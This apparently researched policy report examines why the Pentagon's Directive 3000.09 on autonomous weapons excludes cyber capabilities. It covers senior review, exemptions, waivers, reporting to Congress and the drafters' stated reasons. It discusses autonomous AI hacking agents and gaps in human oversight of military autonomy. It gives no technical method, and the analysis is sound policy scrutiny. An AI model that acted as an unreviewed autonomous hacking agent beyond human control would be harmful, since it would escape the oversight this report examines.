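# The exclusion of cyber capabilities from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

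## The directive and its cyber exclusion

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the United States military's main policy on weapons that can pick out and attack targets on their own. The department issued it in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

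Since 2012, a short clause near the front of the directive has excluded autonomous and semi-autonomous cyber tools from its scope. This cyber exclusion covers simple programs that spread by themselves from one computer to the next. It also covers AI hacking agents, however much they decide alone. An AI hacking agent is an AI system that uses software tools to plan and carry out an intrusion by itself.

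### What the directive is for and whom it binds

A Pentagon directive is an internal order that sets policy for the department and assigns jobs to its offices. The department's leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department replaced the 2012 version partly because it must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, a rule that Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, cited in coverage by Breaking Defense.

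The directive binds the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the defense agencies and every other body inside the department. US Cyber Command, which runs military hacking operations, is a combatant command, so the directive binds it even though the exclusion exempts its main tools. The directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which is outside the Defense Department. Directive 3000.09 would not cover a CIA hacking tool even if the Pentagon deleted the cyber exclusion, and it does not cover a CIA drone either. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's June order on AI in national security, also treats the two separately. It addresses the CIA director and the defense secretary (whom the administration now calls the Secretary of War) individually, and it tells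 only the defense secretary to update the directive.

The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Horowitz told reporters when the 2023 text came out, according to Breaking Defense (2023), though people sometimes mistake it for a ban on killer robots. Its purpose is to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements rarer and less harmful. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

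The Department of Defense's 2023 directive lists many possible causes of failure, including human error, coding errors, lost communications, jamming, decoys, enemy cyberattacks, and unforeseen situations on the battlefield. It calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not to zero, while the weapon still does its job. It specifies that this does not mean making a weapon so cautious that it never engages anything.

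### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapon systems by who selects the target. Once someone has switched on an autonomous weapon system, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has already chosen.

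A semi-autonomous weapon is roughly like a dog fetching a thrown ball. The owner chose the ball, and the dog works out how to get to it. An autonomous weapon is roughly like a guard dog loose in a yard at night. The owner decided when to let it out and how high to build the fence, but the dog decides whom to bite.

A homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular enemy aircraft is semi-autonomous, even though it steers itself after launch. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives an example of an autonomous weapon, the Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s. Autonomous weapons are therefore decades old and do not depend on modern AI.

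A weapon that would choose and strike targets by itself counts as autonomous even if an operator can step in and stop an attack. The phrase "specific target group" covers one particular formation of enemy tanks but not every tank of a given model, so a weapon ordered to hunt for a model of tank also counts as autonomous. Just Security points to a case that the definition does not settle. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then look for the individual tanks, it is hard to say whether the operator or the drones selected those targets.

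How the military uses a weapon matters as well as what the weapon can do. According to Just Security, the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, could carry out a whole attack by itself but in practice reportedly waits for an operator's decision. Just Security concludes that it is run as a semi-autonomous weapon. That is a fair description of practice, but when the department works out which approvals a weapon needs, the directive counts any weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode as autonomous.

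### The wording in 2012 and 2023

The cyber exclusion is one item on a list of things the directive does not apply to. The list had six items in 2012 and has had seven since 2023.

| Excluded in the 2012 text | Excluded in the 2023 text |
|---|---|
| "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations" | "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" |
| Unarmed platforms without a crew | Unarmed platforms, with or without people aboard |
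| Unguided munitions | The same |
| Munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example by laser or wire | The same |
| Mines | The same |
| Unexploded ordnance | The same |
| (no such item) | Autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems |

The department amended the 2012 text once, in May 2017. The amendment, known as Change 1, updated office titles and some references but did not change the exclusion.

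The 2023 wording, which excludes "cyberspace capabilities" rather than "cyberspace systems", may have widened the exclusion. Neither version defines its cyber terms, so their meaning has to come from ordinary military usage. There, a cyberspace capability is a device or program designed to create an effect in or through computer networks. That includes a large automated hacking platform, a single piece of malware, or a gadget for breaking into a wireless network. "Cyberspace systems" is vaguer, and under the old text a lawyer could at least have argued that one small program was not a system.

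The drafters also dropped the words "for cyberspace operations", which had tied the exclusion to a purpose. Suppose engineers built an intrusion program into an armed drone so that the drone could find its target by reading the enemy's network traffic. Under the old wording, someone could have objected that the exclusion did not cover the program because it served an air strike, not a cyberspace operation. That objection has been harder to make since 2023, because the exclusion now depends only on whether the program is a cyber capability.

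The new wording therefore widens the exclusion slightly, though probably not on purpose. Horowitz called the reissue "not a major policy change" and described the aim as clearer language. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons, also found that the new text revised the old policy without radically changing it. Both assessments concern the directive as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence about a change of a few words in one clause. But nearly every military hacking tool is a tool for cyberspace operations, and the exclusion covered those under either wording. The drafters most likely replaced a clumsy phrase with the standard term. If the change has any practical effect, it is on mixed systems like the drone with the intrusion program.

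The seventh item, which was new in 2023, may matter more for software in general. It excludes any autonomous system that is not a weapon system, a term the directive leaves to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms to define. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, in a September 2026 memo on defenses against drones, treated passive sensors as equipment that is not a weapon and so does not need an extensive legal review. The memo is separate from Directive 3000.09 but makes the same distinction. A hacking tool that only maps a network and copies files might also count as a non-weapon, in which case both this item and the cyber exclusion would place it outside the directive.

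The cyber exclusion is broader than the directive's later exemptions for certain kinds of weapon, which waive only the approval of senior officials. A semi-autonomous missile, for example, needs no such approval, but its makers must still design it for human judgment, test it realistically and put it through a legal review. None of the directive applies to cyber capabilities, so any limits on a military hacking tool must come from other rules.

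The exclusion also depends on the means of attack, not the amount of damage. A program that breaks into a power station and destroys a generator creates its effect through a network, so it is a cyberspace capability and the directive does not apply. The directive fully covers a small autonomous drone that drops a grenade on a parked truck, though the drone may do far less harm. Without the exclusion, one could argue that the directive covers the program too, because it applies to both kinetic and "non-kinetic" force (force that does not work by physical impact).

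Although the directive does not cover hacking as a weapon, it does treat hacking as a threat to the weapons it covers. The makers of an autonomous drone must protect it against intrusion, and its testers must check that it can survive in networks that an enemy is attacking.

### Borderline cases

The cyber exclusion does not cover AI targeting software for a missile, even though it is software and may well run on a network. The software helps to create an explosion at the target, which the missile delivers, rather than an effect in or through the enemy's computers. The directive covers both missiles whose onboard software picks the target, which are autonomous weapon systems, and missiles whose software only tracks a target that an operator picked, which are semi-autonomous.

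It is less clear whether the directive covers software used in a headquarters to propose targets. The directive lists "cuing potential targets to operators" among the functions of semi-autonomous weapon systems, which suggests that it covers such software when the software is part of a weapon system. A planning program that serves many weapons but is not part of any of them may not count as a weapon system, in which case the seventh exclusion would apply.

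Several people want to close this gap. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is a weapon system in its own right, and that the definition should be updated to include it. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would similarly require the Pentagon to revise the directive to cover mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, which suggests that the directive does not already cover most planning software. The gap comes from the meaning of "weapon system", so deleting the cyber exclusion would not close it.

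A small drone might carry a hacking payload close to an enemy base to break into its wireless network. The payload is a cyberspace capability and therefore excluded. If the drone carries nothing else, the Pentagon could treat the aircraft as an unarmed platform, which is a separate exclusion, or as part of the device that creates the cyber effect. Either way, the directive does not apply. If the drone also carries a warhead and can choose what to hit with it, the sensible reading is that it is an autonomous weapon system like any other, and the hacking payload should not exempt it from review. But the directive contains no rule for machines that do both, and the 2023 wording gives someone who wants to avoid review a slightly stronger argument than before.

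A jammer uses radio energy to drown a receiver in noise, so it can cut the link between a drone and its pilot without getting inside a computer. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example of the non-lethal, non-kinetic force that an autonomous weapon may use against equipment without senior approval. The example was limited to "some forms" because the term also covered missiles that home in on radars, which are kinetic. The 2023 version removed the example but kept the exemption. An autonomous jammer that works only against equipment therefore does not need senior approval, but it remains subject to the rest of the directive, including the testing requirements.

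Neither version of the directive gives a test for distinguishing electronic attack from a cyberspace capability, and some weapons resemble both. For example, a transmitter might beam malicious code into the computer of an enemy radar. It would use radio energy, as a jammer does, but create its effect inside a computer, as malware does. Its makers would have to test it to the directive's standard if the Pentagon classed it as electronic attack, but not if the Pentagon classed it as a cyberspace capability.

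### The update ordered in 2026

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It replaced the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update of Directive 3000.09. It also called for yearly reviews of the directive to keep up with the "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". The Pentagon had substantively revised the directive only once in its first thirteen years, so yearly reviews would give it more frequent opportunities to reconsider the cyber exclusion.

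The order for the update does not mention cyber capabilities, so a new version could keep, reword or drop the exclusion and still comply. The memorandum's general policy does not clearly favor any of these options. The White House wanted to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which could justify keeping hacking tools excluded, but it also wanted AI systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which could justify including them. The memorandum promised a classified annex on sensitive matters, also within 90 days. The annex could plausibly cover military hacking, and any such rules might never become public.

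Members of Congress worried mostly about the pace of the update. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and their allies, and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risk if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). Horowitz, by then out of government, was less worried. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he said that the 2023 text could adapt to new technologies and that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it fields. On 5 June, the same day that Trump signed his memorandum, the House committee approved its bill with an instruction to update the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

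Just Security noted in late July that the Pentagon's review was still under way. News searches on 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no new version of the directive and no announcement of one. Meanwhile, on 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets dates for choosing the command's leader and consulting Congress, and a target of October 2027 for having the command partly working. The article does not mention Directive 3000.09.

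The lack of press coverage is weak evidence that the Pentagon missed the deadline. It could have finished a new text without publishing it, or published one that reporters overlooked. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. The latest known version is still the one from January 2023, which excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities".

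## What senior review requires of an autonomous weapon

Every American weapon goes through testing, legal checks and management oversight. Directive 3000.09 adds a pair of approvals, called senior review, for many autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense describes this review as "something more" than the standard checks.

### Who submits a weapon and who approves it

The organization that wants the weapon has to request the review from the under secretary of defense for policy. That organization can be the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, Special Operations Command or one of the Pentagon's agencies. Scharre (2023) notes in *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line commentary on the directive, that the 2012 text did not make clear where to send requests. Paul Scharre led the Pentagon group that drafted that text.

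Before formal development, the weapon needs the approval of the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's second-highest officer. Before fielding, it needs approval again, but the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. At either stage, any one of the three officials can stop the weapon by withholding approval.

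Formal development starts fairly late. In smaller programs, it begins after engineers have finished a preliminary design and reduced the main technical risks, so they can do a lot of research and experiments before any senior official signs off. Fielding means making the weapon available for real operations. It includes sending a prototype to a unit for operational use, but excludes tests and exercises.

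The 2023 directive also created an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, with members from the Joint Staff and from the Pentagon's policy, research, acquisition, testing, legal and AI offices. The group tells the services whether a weapon needs senior review and helps them find problems early, but it does not approve anything. It also gathers the information the senior officials need, "to essentially put the paper package together", as Horowitz said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*.

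### The checks at each stage

The Department of Defense directive lists seven things for the officials to verify before formal development and seven more before fielding. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force | The weapon, its controls and the training have demonstrably allowed this |
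| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within the time, area and other limits that commanders intend | No separate check |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets | No separate check |
| Safety and security | The design addresses failures and tampering | The protections are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
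| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including against enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate, and operators can understand the weapon and switch its functions on and off |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI ethical principles | The use of AI will follow those principles |
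| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |

If the Air Force wanted a drone that searches for and destroys mobile missile launchers, it would have to show before development that a commander could limit where and for how long the drone operated. If the drone could not finish an attack within those limits, it would have to break off or request operator input. The Air Force would also have to explain how the drone's design and the plan for using it addressed the risk of mistaking fuel trucks for launchers. Before fielding the drone, the Air Force would need test results, trained operators and a completed legal review.

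The 2012 directive limited only how long an autonomous weapon could operate. The 2023 version added the limit on area. Scharre takes this to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". But the directive sets no maximum time or area. A commander who intends to search a whole province for a week could satisfy the wording, and it would be up to the reviewers to object.

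The check on risks to non-targets was also new in 2023. It addresses the most obvious worry about autonomous weapons, that they will attack the wrong thing. The table shows no matching check before fielding, but the directive's general testing rules partly fill that gap by requiring enough evidence that the finished weapon works as expected and stays within its limits.

The monitoring requirement exists because a weapon that worked in testing can fail later, when the enemy changes tactics or the weapon meets unfamiliar data. There is some reason to doubt that the Pentagon is ready to do this monitoring well. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects in development. Three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's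 guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon office that helps teach its responsible-AI guidelines had filled three of its 10 positions as of February. The survey suggests that some programs would struggle to produce the evidence that senior review requires, but it was not about senior review and some of the projects were at an early stage, so it does not show that reviewers let a bad weapon through.

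### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a US government paper from 2018 that calls the word "a flexible term". The right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare, and even between functions of the same weapon. According to the primer, the standard concerns human decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require anyone to control it by hand.

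The Israeli Harpy drone can circle for up to nine hours, waiting for an enemy radar to switch on. If the American military bought a similar drone, a commander might exercise appropriate judgment by studying the area, deciding where and when the drone should search, and making sure the attack was lawful. Nobody would have to approve the strike on a particular radar. The reviewers could decide that the same amount of human judgment was too little for a drone that targeted people in a city.

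The directive does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who authorizes each attack, though many people, including military officers, have thought it does. CSIS's 2022 paper *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* gives the example of Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones. He said in 2021 that existing policy did not let the military take the human out of the loop. CSIS replied that he was "simply wrong" and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. The directive even exempts many autonomous defenses against drones from senior review.

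The Pentagon itself still adds to the confusion. In June 2026 an official said that the department makes sure "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That may describe what the military does now, but the directive does not require it. The same article, a Bloomberg report, describes new targeting doctrine from April 2026, in which the military anticipates that it may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems".

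### Exemptions

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers. An operator must be able to step in, and the weapon may target only equipment.
- Autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other vehicles with nobody aboard. Again, an operator must be able to step in, and the weapon may target only equipment.
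- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Some jammers qualify, and some cyber tools might if the directive covered them.

The exemptions for defensive weapons are easy to understand, since a ship's crew may have only seconds to deal with a volley of missiles. CSIS points out that dozens of militaries already use automatic missile defenses. But the 2023 directive widened these exemptions. The old text exempted only weapons that defended bases and vehicles with people present. Scharre explains that those people could have shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. Since 2023, a networked weapon can qualify even if it is far from the base it protects.

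The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new. Scharre noted that it does not mention fast or massed attacks, so it covers more situations than the exemption for defending people. An automatic gun on a robotic ship could qualify even when firing at a single slow boat.

The Pentagon's purchasing rules are supposed to make the services record why a weapon is exempt before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders also need senior approval to put an exempt weapon to a different use. For example, a gun that defends a base automatically would need review before a commander could send it to hunt for enemy vehicles.

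### Waivers and modified weapons

The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need", a phrase the directive does not define. Scharre calls the waiver an "escape clause". Under the 2012 directive, the officials who approved weapons had to request a waiver together. Now any one of them can request it, including an official whose approval is required at only one of the two review stages.

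The waiver covers only the two approvals and the checks that go with them. The weapon's makers would still have to follow the directive's rules on design, testing and legal review, but they would not have to convince three senior officials that they had done so.

The services need a new review, at both stages, if a modified weapon differs so much from the approved one that it falls outside what the officials originally approved. The difference can be in its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. If officials approved a drone for attacking radars in the desert, for example, the Air Force would need a new review before using a modified version against trucks in a city.

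This rule partly addresses CSIS's 2022 concern that a full review after every update would make it impossible to retrain machine-learning software on new data, as developers often do. CSIS suggested that officials approve the procedure for making updates and list the changes that would require another review. The 2023 text lists the kinds of changes that can require another review, and ordinary updates need only further testing. But it does not say how large a difference must be to count as "substantial". The services therefore have a reason to seek broad approvals at the start, to leave room for later changes.

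### How often the Pentagon has used the review

Apparently no weapon went through senior review for at least six years after 2012. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". According to Breaking Defense, either no weapon had met the conditions for review or the Pentagon had waived it for those that did. Human Rights Watch also cites a Congressional Research Service report, first issued in 2019, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the process.

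CSIS reported in 2022 that no Pentagon organization had tried to get a weapon through the review, which makes the first explanation more likely. CSIS took this as proof of how demanding the review was. That may be part of the reason, but the exemptions already covered the automatic defenses that the military had used for decades. Some officers also wrongly believed that they could not build autonomous weapons, so they would never have asked for a review.

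There is better evidence that the review was used after the 2023 update. That August, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy said "We have started that process" and that the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The expert also said that the Pentagon was putting the rigor of the new version into practice. At least one weapon had probably entered review by then, although an unnamed official's remark at a conference is weak evidence, and it does not show whether any weapon passed.

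The Pentagon has not provided the details since. Its spokesperson told DefenseScoop in September 2023 that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Officials were still "tight-lipped" in December 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service report drops the earlier statement that no weapon is known to have been through the review, but it does not name one that has.

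More weapons could soon be candidates for senior review. The Trump administration asked Congress for $55 billion for the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225 million, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026). Emil Michael, the research chief, who must approve weapons before formal development, told senators in May that the policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating".

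### Reports to Congress

Congress has passed three laws that require the Pentagon to tell its defense committees about the directive:

- **Changes to the directive.** Since the defense act for fiscal 2024, the secretary of defense has had to report any change within 30 days and explain the reasons.
- **Approvals and refusals.** The fiscal 2025 act requires a yearly report through 2029. Under the U.S. Congress' *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the secretary must list the weapons that officials have approved, refused or exempted by waiver, and those still under review.
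- **Waivers.** The fiscal 2026 act requires notice of each waiver within 30 days. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* specifies that the notice must describe the weapon, give the reason and estimate how long the waiver will last. The same act added legal reviews to the yearly report.

The first yearly report was due on 31 December 2025. It should have shown whether the Pentagon granted any waivers before 2019, because it had to cover all earlier periods the secretary considered relevant. A search found no public account of it. The law requires an unclassified report but allows a classified annex, and does not require the Pentagon to publish either.

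The yearly report also covers only "lethal" autonomous weapons, a term the law does not define. A weapon that stunned people without killing them would need senior review but might not appear in the report. Hacking tools will not appear either, since the directive does not apply to them. But if the Pentagon changed the cyber exclusion, it would have to tell the committees and explain why.

### Criticism of the review

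Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued in 2023 that the review has too many loopholes and too little transparency. They objected to the waiver and to the vagueness of "appropriate levels of human judgment", since the directive does not make clear who decides what is appropriate. They also asked who decides whether a weapon needs review. The working group can advise on that, but the directive does not specify who makes the final decision if a service disagrees.

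Human Rights Watch objected to some of the new wording. The 2012 text required measures to "ensure" that weapons would work properly, while the 2023 text requires "sufficient confidence". Scharre agrees that this is a softer requirement. Human Rights Watch also noted that the Pentagon had replaced "shall" with "will", which sounds less binding. A Pentagon official answered that this was just house style, and the department's style guide does rule out "shall".

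Human Rights Watch also feared, with less reason, that the new definition of "unintended engagement" would ignore harm to civilians near a legitimate target. The official replied that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The full definition supports the Pentagon here, because a part that Human Rights Watch did not quote covers excessive collateral damage.

The deeper disagreement is about whether some weapons should be banned outright. Human Rights Watch wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that operate without meaningful human control. Under senior review, the Pentagon could field both kinds if the officials approved. The US government has argued that automated targeting can strike military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians, according to the Congressional Research Service. If that is true of a particular weapon, banning it would lead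 to more deaths. But the argument depends on how well the weapon works, and the public cannot check how carefully officials reviewed it.

The Pentagon has said little about why it keeps the reviews secret. When Human Rights Watch and other groups asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through the review, a Pentagon official said the department was "constantly having conversations about weapon systems" but would not discuss individual ones. There are good reasons to keep a new weapon's details from an enemy, but they don't seem to prevent the Pentagon from publishing how many weapons it has approved, refused or waived through.

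## Why cyber was left out in 2012 and again in 2023

Two people who worked on the directive have publicly explained why it excludes cyber capabilities. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting in 2012, wrote that it was hard enough to create a policy on autonomous weapons without adding cyber operations. Michael Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive in 2023, said that other policies already governed cyber systems. Any other explanation is an inference, and most of these explain only part of the exclusion.

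### The official reason

On a call with reporters on 25 January 2023, the day the new directive took effect, Horowitz said that cyber systems "were excluded, I believe, from the original directive" and that the update did not change this, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*. He added that other policies govern how the military develops, deploys and uses cyber systems, and that the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement "at this time".

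This explains why the Pentagon kept the exclusion, but not why it was created. Horowitz did not name the other policies or say whether they have the same requirements as the directive, such as realistic testing or a clear way for operators to switch a weapon off. A policy can specify who may order an attack with a hacking tool without requiring anyone to test whether the tool stays on its target.

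Horowitz drew a similar distinction for physical weapons in a March 2026 interview, Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. He said the directive concerns how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons, while separate policy and law govern whether a person makes the decision to use force. By the same logic, rules for approving cyber operations would not replace the directive's rules for building and testing weapons. But his 2023 answer also mentioned policies on development, so the Pentagon may have equivalent rules for cyber tools, though he gave reporters no way to check.

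He defended the directive's exemptions in much the same way in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), writing that defensive and non-lethal weapons are exempt from senior review because existing reviews are enough to ensure their safety. But the rest of the directive still applies to those weapons. Cyber tools are exempt from all of it, so other policies would have to do much more to ensure their safety.

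Horowitz's answer, which he qualified with "at this time," was a judgment about the tools and rules of early 2023. ChatGPT was two months old, and the Pentagon had little reason to plan for language models that could carry out an intrusion by themselves. His judgment may still be correct, but confirming it would require comparing existing cyber policies with what AI hacking agents can do. The Pentagon has not said publicly whether anyone has made that comparison.

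### The lead drafter's reason

In *Army of None* (2018), a book about autonomous weapons, Scharre writes that the drafters left cyber out because they knew it would be hard to get any new policy on autonomy through the bureaucracy. Adding cyber operations "would have multiplied the complexity of the problem", and the drafters would very likely have "accomplished nothing at all". He says they did not consider autonomous cyberweapons "uninteresting or unimportant".

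Scharre gives only bureaucracy and complexity as reasons for leaving cyber out. He notes that few people outside the field understood cyberwarfare, partly because of its secrecy, and that even experts disagreed about what a "cyberweapon" was. The idea of an autonomous weapon was also new, so the drafters would have had to define two unfamiliar terms at once. The number of offices that would have had to agree may have added to the difficulty, since a rule about hacking would presumably have needed support from the people in charge of military hacking, but Scharre does not mention this.

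Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, shows how hard this would have been. Scharre compares it to a homing missile, because people chose the target and the program carried out the attack. That would make it semi-autonomous. But it also copied itself onto many computers that were not its target. The drafters would have had to decide whether infecting such a computer counted as engaging a target, even if the program did nothing else to it. The directive's definitions work reasonably well for missiles but don't settle this question.

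Officials still disagreed about autonomy in cyberspace when Scharre interviewed them for the book. An official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, saw a role for it only in defense. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, was willing to let a machine launch a counterattack, though he admitted that it might accidentally crash an airplane. If senior officials could not agree by then, a working group would probably have struggled to agree in 2012.

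Scharre's account is the best evidence about 2012, but it is one person's memory, published six years later. He also had some motive to remember a practical reason. In C4ISRNET's *Five questions on autonomous weapons and the future of war* (2018), he said that autonomous weapons in cyberspace worried him more than physical ones, because malware can copy itself and act too fast for people to respond. Someone with that view would not want to say he had left cyber out because it seemed unimportant.

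No drafts or minutes from the working group have become public, so it is unclear whether an early draft covered cyber tools, who proposed the exclusion, or whether Cyber Command or the intelligence agencies objected to a broader rule. The officials who approved the text may also have had reasons that the drafters never heard.

By 2023, the danger Scharre described had mostly passed. The directive had existed for ten years, so if talks about cyber had failed, the Pentagon could have reissued the rest of the text anyway. But the people revising the directive mainly wanted to clarify it, and extending it to every autonomous hacking tool would have been a much bigger change.

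There was also little sign of outside pressure to include cyber. In 2022, CSIS listed four issues for the update to address, including how to handle retrained software and which weapons needed review. It noted the cyber exemption but did not suggest changing it. Scharre did not discuss the exclusion in his notes on the 2023 text, despite his earlier worries. He had said he would comment only on the most significant changes, so this does not mean he approved.

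Scharre never claimed that cyber tools in general were safe enough to leave out, so his explanation gives no reason to think that AI hacking agents are. The drafting might be even harder now. The same AI model can break into a network or help a programmer fix a bug, so the drafters would have to decide whether the weapon is the model, the software around it or the two together. But failure would do less harm than in 2012, because the rest of the directive would stay in force.

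### Speed and established practice

The idea that the Pentagon excluded cyber tools to allow faster attacks goes back to the month the directive came out. Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* (2012) reported that the exemption gave military programmers more freedom to automate and would let officials launch cyber operations more quickly. It added that the military wanted automation because it had too few specialists to do the work by hand. The article quoted no official who gave speed or staffing as the reason for the exclusion.

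There is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted this automation. Nextgov reported that in its request for proposals for Plan X, a program to build a system for planning and managing cyber operations, the Pentagon asked how planners could mark actions for the system to carry out "without operator monitoring" and how a mission could continue if communications failed. In 2016, while discussing lethal force, Work said the United States would hand authority to machines only for things faster than human reactions, "like cyber or electronic warfare", according to *Army of None*.

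But the need for speed is a poor explanation for excluding cyber from the whole directive. Jammers and missile defenses also have to act faster than people can, yet the drafters exempted many of them only from senior review. They could have treated cyber tools the same way. Senior review ends before fielding, so it would not delay an attack with a tool the military already had. It could delay new tools, but that concern was at least as strong in 2023 as in 2012. The concern is stronger still for AI hacking agents, whose developers may want to change the underlying model every few months.

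CSIS suggested a different rationale in 2022, saying that the policy recognizes cyber weapons, like missile defenses, as already widely used and accepted. This fits Scharre's description of the 2012 directive as a set of traffic lights. Familiar uses of autonomy got a green light, while new ones got a yellow light, meaning they needed senior review.

Established practice, like speed, would justify exempting cyber tools from senior review but not from the directive's other requirements. If the drafters had exempted them only from that review, they would still have had to write design and testing rules that made sense for malware. Scharre's account explains why they would have wanted to avoid this, which is another reason to prefer it.

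In 2023, established practice was still a reasonable argument for excluding most military hacking tools, but it does not extend to AI hacking agents. In 2018, Scharre wrote that malware could not modify itself after release, and that any updates came from people. Mike Walker, who ran a DARPA contest between automated hacking systems in 2016, told him that nobody knew how to make software that could write new code to achieve a goal. Walker compared predicting its invention to predicting the invention of time travel. AI hacking agents can now write new code during an intrusion. Under the directive's logic, such a new use of autonomy should get a yellow light.

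### The presidential process

Carter signed the directive on 21 November 2012, within weeks of President Obama approving Presidential Policy Directive 20, a separate policy on cyber operations. It would have made sense for the Pentagon to leave cyber out of its own directive while the White House was setting up its process, because a public Pentagon rule could have conflicted with the president's policy or needed rewriting almost immediately.

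The timing is the only real evidence for this. Scharre does not mention the presidential policy when he explains the exclusion, even though it had been public for years when his book came out. He may have left it out because he had learned about it through classified work, or because it played no part in the exclusion. The two policies also dealt with different decisions. *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies* (2018) describes the presidential policy as governing offensive and defensive cyber operations, whereas Directive 3000.09 mainly governs how the military builds, tests and fields weapons.

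The new process may have made the Pentagon less willing to add reviews later. Several officials complained that consulting other agencies slowed or stalled cyber operations, according to War on the Rocks. But those complaints came after the process began, so they can't explain the 2012 decision.

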